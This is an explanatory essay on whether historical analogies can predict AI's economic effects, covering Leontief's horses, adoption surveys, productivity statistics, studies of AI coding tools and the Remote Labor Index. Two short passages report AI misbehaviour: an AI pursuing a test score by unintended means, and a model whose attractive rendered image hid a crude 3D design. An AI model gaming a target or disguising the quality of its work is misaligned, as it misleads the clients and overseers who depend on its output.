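At ordinary growth rates, a country that is 11 months late ends up only very slightly behind. The table shows how much larger the leader's economy would be if two countries started equal and the follower took the same path some time later.

| Annual growth | Follower 11 months behind | Follower 10 years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times as large | 1.2 times as large |
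| 25% | 1.23 times as large | 9 times as large |
| 45% | 1.41 times as large | 41 times as large |

If AI raised growth to the rates that Hanson and Cotra discuss, a lead of under a year would matter a great deal. At 25% growth, a ten-year lead would open a gap about as wide as the one between Britain and China in 1913. At 45%, the gap would be far wider than the one between those two countries in 1950. However, the relevant delay is in putting AI to use. A country could have an excellent model within months and still take a decade to reorganise its hospitals, unless AI did much of the reorganising.

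A fixed delay also does not make the gap widen forever. While both countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies stays constant, and once the leader's growth slows, the follower begins to catch up. Followers can grow faster than the pioneer did because they can copy it. Britain took more than fifty years after 1820 to double its income per person, while China took roughly ten after 1978.

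The leading country might try to stop others from copying its technology. Britain banned skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, but Samuel Slater sailed to America in 1789 having memorised the design of a spinning mill. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chips are harder to copy from memory than spinning machines, and the Council notes that Chinese developers still train almost all their models on American hardware. Such controls could prolong a country's lead when fast growth makes that lead most valuable.

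A second divergence would probably be most dangerous for countries that are not competing in AI at all. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, according to the Council, partly because many people there have no electricity. The Council thinks some could skip a stage by using AI on smartphones, as many people got a mobile phone without having had a landline. But phones also need charging, and a clinic or workshop without reliable power would gain little from a cheaper model.

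## The view that no past technology is a good guide to AI

The writers discussed so far disagree about which past change AI resembles, but they all use history to predict what AI will do. Others think this is a mistake, either because AI is too unlike any earlier technology or because a handful of past cases cannot support a forecast.

### What AI may do that earlier machines could not

Steam engines and electric motors replaced muscle and left the thinking to people. In 1982 the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief argued that computers were ending this division. He warned that machines were taking over "the functions of the human nervous system", so past experience was no longer a reliable guide (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). A recent essay by oliviahelens, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes the same argument about today's AI, because it emulates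 human thought while earlier technologies complemented it.

However, earlier machines replaced some mental work as well as physical work. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations, until electronic machines replaced them. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, noted that a million long-distance telephone calls had needed several thousand switchboard operators thirty years earlier and now needed a few dozen. But each of these machines took over a single mental task, and people could move to others. AI would be new if it could do most mental tasks, including the ones that displaced workers would otherwise move to.

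AI systems can also act towards goals. If one approach fails, an AI system told to raise a test score may try another, including one its developers never wanted, whereas a motor whose belt snaps keeps spinning. And AI may help to design its successors. Steam engines helped to supply their own fuel by pumping water out of coal mines, but engineers still had to design the next engine.

Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) accepts that the idea behind modern AI goes back to the 1950s, but argues that enough growth in scale has produced something fundamentally new. It concludes that people do not understand AI well enough to make confident predictions or comparisons. If AI is unlike anything before it, predictions of disaster or abundance also deserve less confidence.

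### Leontief's horses

Leontief compared workers with horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways and the telegraph spread (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015, *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*). The decline came with the car and the tractor. The number of horses kept off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). Farm horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. The table combines Olmstead and Rhode's figures with those in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959).

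| Year | Horses and mules on American farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | under 3 million | 97% |

The decline in farm horses and mules took forty years and got steeper over time. In 1940 about half of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and fewer than 5% had a tractor but no horses or mules. Someone visiting farms that year could reasonably have expected farmers to keep using both.

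In his 1979 article, Leontief used horses to show that a standard measure of productivity can mislead. Suppose a district harvests 1,000 tonnes of wheat a year with 100 horses, or 10 tonnes per horse. If tractors replace 90 of the horses and the harvest stays the same, output per horse rises to 100 tonnes, even though farmers need far fewer horses. Rising output per worker therefore does not prove that employers will keep needing workers.

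In 1983 Leontief wrote that the role of humans in production was "bound to diminish" as the role of horses had. A fuller quotation in Fabius Maximus' *Lessons for us about AI from the horse apocalypse* (2017) shows that he based this on workers who follow "specific instructions", which leaves out much human work. Unemployment was above 10% when he wrote, but it did not keep rising as he feared, and Conversable Economist points out that it has fallen to 5.5% or lower several times since. In 2016 a newspaper column, *Jobs threatened by machines*, reported that most economists still rejected the analogy.

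Leontief relied on history too, rejecting the past experience of workers as a guide but using that of horses. Whether horses are the right comparison depends on whether AI can do nearly all the work people do, as tractors and cars eventually did nearly all the work of horses.

### Few cases with known endings

Even if AI did resemble earlier technologies, there would be very few to learn from. Farming, industry, electricity and computing are only four cases, and the last three overlap. Electricity helped sustain industrial growth, and computers run on electricity, so their histories are not independent evidence.

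People also chose these cases because they already knew that the technologies had changed the world, so the cases cannot show how often people wrongly expect a technology to do so. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", but nuclear power now supplies only about a tenth of the world's electricity. People rarely cite it when predicting how much AI will change the world.

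People facing something new look for a familiar past situation, as a Rockefeller Foundation article on AI metaphors points out, and when several are available they can pick the one that suits their argument. In 1965, American officials who wanted to send more troops to Vietnam cited Munich, where Britain and France had given way to Hitler, and Korea, where American troops had stopped an invasion. George Ball, who opposed them, cited the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954.

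Suppose each of four independent cases has an even chance of supporting some claim about AI. There is a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) that at least one supports the claim, and the same chance that at least one supports the opposite claim. A precedent is therefore almost no evidence unless the person citing it has a reason for choosing that case over the others.

### Three policies for one AI system

An AI system that could plan laboratory experiments as well as a good biologist would help hospitals find drugs, take over much of the work of laboratory staff, and help a criminal make a dangerous virus. Each comparison draws attention to one of these effects.

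| AI is like | Main concern | Likely policy |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Hospitals that cannot get or afford it | Wide release, technical standards, subsidies for poorer areas |
| Industrialisation | Staff who lose work or bargaining power | Retraining, wage insurance, a say for workers |
| Nuclear weapons | Criminals and hostile states | Licences, guarded computers, inspections, a treaty |

A government could adopt parts of all three, but it would have to choose between releasing the system widely and keeping it in a few hands. It cannot settle that choice by looking at history, because it would need to know how much the system helps someone make a virus and whether laboratories could detect the attempt.

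The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 such comparisons in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023). He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, its uses, or its side effects. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons directs policymakers' attention to races between states and the spread of dangerous technology, while comparing it to electricity directs their attention to wide use and the distribution of the gains.

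Maas gives an example from American law, which largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker might share some of that protection if courts treat the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but could be liable for false statements if they treat it as the author of its answers. He also cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing more than people who read about it as a "virus", though most people in both groups preferred tough policing.

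Maas does not want policymakers to give up analogies. He writes that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for a metaphor used to draw attention to a problem, but not for a comparison used to make a forecast. If someone says AI will take forty years to raise productivity because electricity did, and AI takes ten years, the comparison was wrong about the timing.

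### Nuclear weapons, computing and language

Two papers from 2025 propose better comparisons. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) uses three at once: nuclear technology for AI's risks, the industrial revolution for its effects on work, and the spread of personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for how people adopt it. Makrehchi considers the three complementary and argues that ordinary uses of AI need standards and audits, while extreme ones need strict controls. Makrehchi also notes a weakness in the nuclear comparison. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, whereas anyone can copy an AI model cheaply once its files are public.

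Makrehchi argues that no past change was a complete break, because institutions eventually absorbed each one. One example is the exchange of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492. European states absorbed that change, but the Aztec and Inca states did not survive it. Studying only the institutions that survived a change makes its history look more reassuring.

More usefully, Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI is still following a familiar pattern:

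- Do simple trends still predict how well new models perform?
- Do people still have to oversee improvements to AI systems?
- Do audits and incident reports reduce harm?
- Do computing power, energy and data still limit progress?
- Can schools, labour markets and laws adapt within years?

The tests replace an argument about resemblance with things people can check, though Makrehchi sets no thresholds for most of them.

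In *Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025), the closest parallels are spoken language, writing and the printing press. Writing let people store what they could not remember, and printing made copies cheap. AI goes further, the paper argues, because it can produce new text and analysis as well as store them. Fang and colleagues express the idea in an equation:

mental output = A × (c × C)^α × K^β × (e × E)^γ

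In the formula for output, C is human mental capacity, K is the knowledge people can reach, E is their effort, and A is everything else. The exponents add up to 1. Writing and printing raised K, while AI multiplies capacity by c and effort by e. If the exponent on capacity (α) is 0.4 and the exponent on effort (γ) is 0.3, an AI system that doubled both capacity and effort would multiply output by 2^0.7, an increase of about 62%.

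In this equation, output is zero without people, so it can describe AI that helps people think but not AI that replaces them. Fang and colleagues add a separate equation in which AI performs whole tasks alone, but writing is no precedent for that, because it cannot perform a task without a person. The comparison also fits badly with their expectation that AI will spread quickly, because writing is about 5,000 years old and most of the world's adults could not read until the twentieth century.

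### Whether people can do without comparisons

People living through earlier changes also thought theirs was unique. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted widespread "technological unemployment". In 1964 a group of scientists and social theorists warned President Lyndon Johnson that automated production would need less and less human labour. Brynjolfsson and McAfee list these warnings and note that jobs and real wages have risen fairly steadily since the mid-nineteenth century.

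People who call AI uniquely disruptive may also forget how disruptive earlier machines were. The share of Americans working in farming fell from 25–30% to 2–3% in the fifty years before Leontief's 1982 article, according to Conversable Economist.

However, false alarms are weaker evidence than they seem. In 1831 the owner of an English coach service predicted "annihilation" by the railways. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 to one within about three years. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Anyone who concluded in 1901 that machines always create more work for horses would soon have been proved wrong.

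Rejecting every comparison would leave governments to predict AI's effects mostly by intuition. A minister who has to decide this year whether to pay for retraining, for example, needs some forecast of how AI will affect jobs. Economic theory helps, but economists estimate the numbers in their models from past data. A more practical approach is to compare one feature at a time and name the cause that AI and the earlier case would have to share for the comparison to hold.

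### What horses can show about wages

Leontief's comparison works best as a limited claim about why farmers stopped keeping horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives the example of a farm that has 3 acres to plough each day and can sell any spare haulage. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (equal to moving 5 tons over one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles.

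Working alone, the tractor would spend three-fifths of the day ploughing and then haul 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can haul 30 ton-miles. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day, although the tractor is better at both jobs. Economists call this comparative advantage, and some of them use it to argue that people will always have useful work.

Suppose haulage earns 10 cents a ton-mile and the horse costs 80 cents a day to keep. The horse adds $1 a day, so the farmer keeps it. If more tractors and lorries push the price of haulage down to 6 cents, the horse adds only 60 cents and the farmer sells it, even though it works as well as before and still has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

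The same could happen to people, for the same reason, if a machine could do nearly all their tasks so cheaply that what a person added was worth less than that person needed to live on. Cheaper goods might not prevent this. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but horses also needed stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time. AI could likewise make legal advice almost free without lowering rents much.

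The comparison between workers and horses would fail if people kept paying for human work for its own sake, as they do with theatre and sport. Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, argues that when machines make some goods cheap, customers spend the savings on something else, often services that need a lot of human labour. Horses had no such services to move into. But according to an earlier article published by the World Economic Forum (2015), the standard argument that new industries will employ displaced workers would have applied just as well to horses. Albrecht's answer to this kind of objection depends on what customers want, and the popularity of recorded music shows that they do not always insist on a live performer.

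Albrecht also calculates a minimum for labour's share of income. If 15% of spending still went to services in which labour accounted for at least 30% of the cost, workers would receive at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% of all income. If they receive about 60% today, the economy would have to grow to about 13 times its current size for their total pay to stay the same at that minimum share. The 15% is an assumption, so the calculation shows only that human work could survive.

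What happened to horses does not show how people would respond to falling wages. Leontief himself wrote in 1979 that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. He wanted shorter working hours and extra income for workers' families. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can own machines and can revolt.

### Choices made by companies and governments

People who compare AI with past technologies and people who call it unprecedented both often describe it as following a trajectory, as if nobody were steering it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this "technological determinism", the belief that a technology's nature determines its effects on society. Makrehchi also thinks outcomes depend more on institutions than on what the technology can do.

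Even the tractor replaced the horse partly for reasons other than its merits. According to Olmstead and Rhode, supporters of the horse complained that local banks accepted tractors but not horses as security for loans. Farmers bought or rented more land to make their tractors profitable. Governments paved roads for cars, which made horses less useful in towns.

Companies and governments are making similar choices about AI. A company can design a system to check a radiologist's work or to replace the radiologist. A government can tax wages more heavily than software, which gives employers a reason to automate, or it can do the reverse. Calling the result a wave or a revolution makes it harder to see who made these decisions and who could change them.

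Competition limits these choices, as it did when farming spread. But governments can decide whether to make a rule that covers every hospital, which would remove much of the pressure on any one hospital to replace its radiologists.

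## Is AI spreading and raising output faster than earlier technologies?

Statistics already allow a comparison of AI with earlier technologies on how fast people adopt it and how much it adds to output. Adoption figures depend heavily on what a survey counts. American estimates of AI use for 2025 and 2026 range from 6% to 78%, but they contradict each other less than they seem to.

### What surveys count as use

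Suppose a town's ten employers are an insurer with 91 staff and nine shops with one worker each. Everyone works 40 hours a week. Only the insurer uses AI, and last week 40 of its staff used it for six hours each. So 10% of the town's firms use AI, 91% of its workers are employed by a firm that uses AI, 40% of workers used it last week, and workers used it for 6% of the hours they worked (240 out of 4,000).

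The American figures vary in much the same way.

| What the survey counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% | November 2025 |
| Adults under 65 who use generative AI at all | 54.6% | 2025 |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Workers who used it for their job last week | 39.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | September to October 2026 |
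| Work hours in which generative AI helped | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Work hours that it saved | 2.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |

The 78% comes from a survey of executives, which Jeffrey Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares with two other surveys. The figures for adults, workers and hours come from a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes their results in sources including *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025), FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The share of firms comes from the Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey, charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

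Jeffrey Allen thinks the gap between firms and workers is mainly due to firm size. Firms with at least 250 staff make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI most. Size cannot explain the whole gap, however. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, rising only to 32% when firms are weighted by workforce. The rest of the gap with the 78% figure probably comes from differences in who answers and what they count as AI use. Allen suggests that firms answering the Census may think only of substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to say their company uses AI.

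Survey wording also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that the share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about any business function. Most of that jump came from the new question. Because of Trump's order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October 2026, and this change in wording may disrupt the series again.

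The old series also caused a false alarm in September 2025, when a chart by the investment company Apollo appeared to show large firms giving up AI, with use down from about 14% to 12%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) updated the chart a year later. Based on the broader survey question, use among firms with at least 250 staff had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

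The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the business customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, paid for an AI product in September 2026. That share is over twice the Census figure for AI use, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample of firms.

Most use is still light. In the Census working paper, 57% of firms using AI applied it in three or fewer business areas, most often sales and marketing. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but that at least half use it on fewer than 3% of job tasks.

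### AI beside electricity, computers and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compared generative AI with the personal computer and the internet by counting years from each technology's first mass-market product. For the computer, they chose the IBM PC of August 1981. PYMNTS's *AI Being Embraced at Twice the Speed of Web and PCs* reports their finding that 39.5% of adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years, compared with 20% for computers and the internet at a similar stage. The economists found that AI had spread at work only about as fast as the PC.

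Since then, AI use at work has probably grown beyond computer use at the same stage. About a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after the IBM PC came out, and the share did not approach half until about 1993. Generative AI reached 45% of workers in three and a half years.

Early electricity records count connected homes rather than people who used electricity. The next table therefore mixes homes and adults, and its last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

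| Technology | Counted from | Reached half of | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's power station, 1882 | American homes, about 1925 | 43 |
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | American homes, 2000 | 19 |
| Internet | Commercial opening, about 1995 | American homes, 2001 | 6 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | American adults, 2025 | Under 3 |

Each technology spread faster than the one before it, partly because it could build on earlier ones. An IBM PC cost at least $1,565 in 1981, whereas anyone with a phone and an internet connection could try ChatGPT for free. AI's apparent speed also depends on the starting date. Counted from 2020, when OpenAI first sold access to a large language model, generative AI took about five years to reach half of adults, hardly faster than the internet.

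Electric motors' share of factory power measured how much work they did, and the closest equivalent for AI is its share of work hours. Motors supplied less than 5% of factory power in 1899, sixteen years after the first factories ran on electricity. AI reached 6.3% of work hours in three and a half years. That is much faster, but an hour counts as AI-assisted even if AI helped only slightly, whereas a motor supplied all the power for the machine it drove.

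### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to claims of record adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor accept almost none of this as evidence of record speed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they argue that what matters is how many people use AI, for how long and for what. They particularly criticise the chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users, which compares it with Instagram and Facebook, which are of little use until one's friends have joined, and Spotify, which was invitation-only at first. Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, grew as fast as ChatGPT but proved "something of a dud". After reaching 100 million users in two months, ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

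In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included software that types up dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

This argument rebuts the chart, but it is weaker against the surveys by Bick and colleagues, which measure how often and for how many hours people use AI at work. The surveys support Narayanan and Kapoor on depth, since 6.3% of work hours is a small share. They offer less support on speed, because that share grew by about half between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

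The guide's example of ChatGPT's little-used "thinking" models also shows that some of the delay in adopting AI can be removed quickly. Use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to one automatically. People had seemed slow to learn, but part of the problem was that few of them opened the menu, and OpenAI fixed that with an update. Other delays, such as the time it takes to reorganise a hospital, can't be fixed this way.

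### What data centres have added to output

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that American companies are spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate the effect on gross domestic product (GDP). By the third quarter of 2026, spending above the earlier trend equalled 1.3% of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

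Imports account for almost all of the difference. If a company spends $100 on a data centre and $75 of that goes on equipment from abroad, American output rises by $25. Furman assumed this 75% import share and noted that the true share may be higher, which would make the effect smaller. In the model, the extra demand also pushes up interest rates, which holds back house-building and other investment. Rising share prices added about as much to GDP as AI investment did, because people who feel richer spend more. The boom as a whole had therefore raised GDP by about 0.6%.

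Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, gives a much larger estimate. He credits AI investment with 1.3 percentage points of recent U.S. growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Furman's figure is a more defensible estimate of how different the economy would be without the boom, because it allows for imports and for what the boom displaced. Furman warns that his figure comes from a single model.

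Neither number measures whether AI makes anyone more productive. Furman leaves productivity gains out of his calculation, but he thinks a small gain may be visible "if you squint".

### American productivity since 2022

Output per hour in American business rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The rise within the quarter was about 1.2%, which would compound to 4.9% if it continued for a year. The Bureau first estimated the annual rate at 3.6%, so a single quarter's figure deserves little weight. Over the full year, productivity rose by 2.4%.

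| Period | Growth in output per hour, a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Productivity growth has therefore recovered from a poor decade to roughly its long-run average. It is still below the rate of nearly 3% that computing brought from 1995, and far below the rate in American factories in the 1920s.

Most economists who have looked at AI's contribution to the recovery have found that it was small. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, conclude that the recovery probably reflects causes older than generative AI, though they expect large and lasting gains later. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, traced most of the improvement to a few industries. Industries that used more AI tended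 to improve faster, but this explained little of the national change. Manufacturing productivity has risen by only 0.3% a year since the end of 2019.

The time workers say they save puts a rough ceiling on how much generative AI has raised productivity. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* reports an estimate by Bick and colleagues that it could have raised American productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024, when workers reported saving about 1.6% of their hours. If the gain grew in proportion to the latest figure of 2.2% of hours, it would be about 1.5%, or a little over 0.4% a year since ChatGPT appeared. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that annual productivity growth rose by about 1.1 percentage points, from 1.3% in 2013–2019 to 2.4% since 2022. Generative AI could account for at most around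 two-fifths of that rise, and only if workers were right about the time they saved and spent all of it on more work.

Some economists are more hopeful. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the productivity J-curve, wrote that the 2025 data show firms moving from investment into a "harvest phase". His co-author Daniel Rock thinks the statistics now reflect the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to show up in them. This would explain why the pickup began so early. It would also put the delay for that earlier generation of AI at ten years or more, somewhat shorter than for electricity or computing.

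The national accounts cannot show whether AI is raising output faster than earlier technologies did, because they have no separate line for AI (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*). Managers should know more about their own firms. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, less than half a percent a year.

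According to the Bureau's release, workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. People worried about another Engels' pause will notice that figure, but AI cannot be the main cause because the share had been falling for about twenty years before ChatGPT.

### Where the gains stall

If AI saves so much time on particular tasks, the gains must be getting lost before they reach national output. Two studies from 2026 measure them at some of the stages in between.

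*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that colleagues have reviewed and accepted. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and removes the general trend by using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

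Almost nothing changed when the order went out, but the company came close to its target in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with practice, reaching about one and a half times the old level under the strictest comparison. Working longer explains at most a fifth of the increase, and the extra pull requests were larger than before. The gains were mostly in newer parts of the code, with almost none in the oldest parts.

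The difficulty moved to review, where each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check and people increasingly approved them without comment. Within months, automated reviewers were covering more of the code than human reviewers. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes later, which is reassuring, but some software faults take years to appear.

The company paid for AI tools without limit, which made it an unusually good place for AI to succeed, and He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Engineers also have a reason to produce more pull requests once a company announces that it will count them.

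In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked output from code changes to software releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who took up AI tools with similar ones who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work alone. But MIT Sloan reports that developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports 20% more releases, alongside 741% more lines of code. In four app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately and total app use did not rise.

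Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do, such as deciding what to build and checking it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one input can stand in for another, and at zero it cannot do so at all. If coding and human work matter equally, which is an assumption for the sake of the example, the standard formula is

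output = (½ × coding⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. With both inputs at 1, output is 1. If coding rises to 2.8, the 180% increase that the study found, output rises to 1.24. Infinite coding would bring it only to 1.26. If people could also do their part twice as fast, output would rise to about 2.27. So on this estimate, even a far better coding tool would add almost nothing unless review and planning also got faster.

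The study also has limits. Developers who choose new tools may differ from those they were matched with, and counting saved changes is a poor way to measure work because AI tools may save more often. New apps need time to find users, and the small programs people write with AI for themselves never reach an app store.

### Figures that would separate the slow and fast views

These findings fit the slow view well. Narayanan and Kapoor expected wide but shallow use, learning that takes months or years, and gains that stall where people and institutions have to change. But most people who expect AI to speed up growth also expect a stage like this. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed why a few slow tasks would hold back total output until machines took them over. At the company that He and colleagues studied, machines began taking over review within months after it became a problem. Weak national figures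 in 2026 are therefore poor evidence against the fast view.

The share of work hours with AI help will distinguish between the two views, but not soon. It has risen by about 1.3 percentage points a year. At that pace, AI will help with half of all work hours in about 2061. If the share instead keeps growing at its recent proportional rate of 28% a year, it will reach half in about 2034. Factory electricity took twenty years to go from 5% to 53%, and on that timetable AI would pass half in the mid-2040s. At the end of 2028, the share would be 9% on the straight line and 12% on the faster curve, a gap too small for a survey to detect with much confidence.

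Other figures could diverge sooner. The thresholds below are rough.

| Measure | Latest figure | If AI spreads slowly | If growth is speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in output per hour | 2.4% | Between 1.5% and 3% into the 2030s | Above 3% for several years, then above 5% |
| Extra software releases from AI tools | 20–30% | Still far behind the growth in code | Catching up as AI takes over review |
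| Executives who report no effect on productivity | Nine in ten | Still a majority in 2029 | A small minority by 2029 |
| Where productivity improves | A few industries | Slowly in more of them | First in work done on computers, then in medicine and manufacturing |

To prove the fast view, productivity growth would have to keep accelerating after the usual period of catching up. Growth above 3% would not be enough, since growth in the computing era nearly reached that rate and then faded. Even 5% is far below the 20 to 30% in Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

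Narayanan and Kapoor have made one dated prediction, that the world of 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They decline to describe 2035, so another ten years of slow growth would fit their view, but rapid growth would not clearly contradict any forecast they had made. Supporters of the fast view can also explain away slow growth, because they can always say that AI has not yet automated the last slow task. Software is the best early test of their view, because programmers don't need patients, laboratories or new buildings, and AI already writes and reviews much of their code. If people still are not getting noticeably more or better software by 2029, it will be hard to argue that drug development or construction is about to accelerate.

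## Can AI replace people in work and research?

Slow tasks hold back software releases and new drugs only as long as people have to do them. An essential task that machines cannot do limits how fast the economy can grow, but it also keeps people's labour valuable. If no such task is left, both effects disappear, and the history of industrial wages becomes a much weaker guide to how AI will affect wages.

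### When machines take over the last task

Imagine an island of 100 people who live on a single product, crates of supplies. Each crate takes three hours of planning and one hour of handling. Everyone works 40 hours a week, so the island has 4,000 hours of labour and produces 1,000 crates. An hour of work is worth a quarter of a crate.

AI then takes over the planning at almost no cost. People spend all their time on handling, and output rises to 4,000 crates. Better planning software would not raise output further, because nobody is free to handle more crates. But employers are now short only of handlers, and competition for them can push pay up to nearly a whole crate an hour.

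Finally, robots learn to handle crates, and they do the work a person does in an hour for a tenth of a crate. No employer will now pay a person more than that for an hour of handling.

| Who does the work | Crates a week | Most that an hour of human work can earn |
|---|---|---|
| People plan and handle | 1,000 | 0.25 crates |
| AI plans, people handle | 4,000 | 1 crate |
| Machines plan and handle | Limited only by the number of machines | 0.1 crates |

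Pay quadruples as AI improves, then falls to 60% below where it started, so rising wages would be poor evidence that people were safe. British wages recovered after Engels' pause because the new machines still needed people, as in the middle row. The last row is closer to what happened to Leontief's horses, though islanders who owned robots could still live well.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures how much paid computer work AI can do from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built it with the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, totalling over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. That is about 25 hours and $580 a project. An AI system gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what a paid professional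 delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes some of the projects. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did much better than earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional. For a bathroom design, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that hid how crude its 3D model was.

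When the index came out in October 2025, the best score was 2.5%, and Scale AI concluded that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation. Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the model the company released in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. The models improved, but part of the rise came from better equipment. The Center for AI Safety gave the 2026 models it tested more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it passed review.

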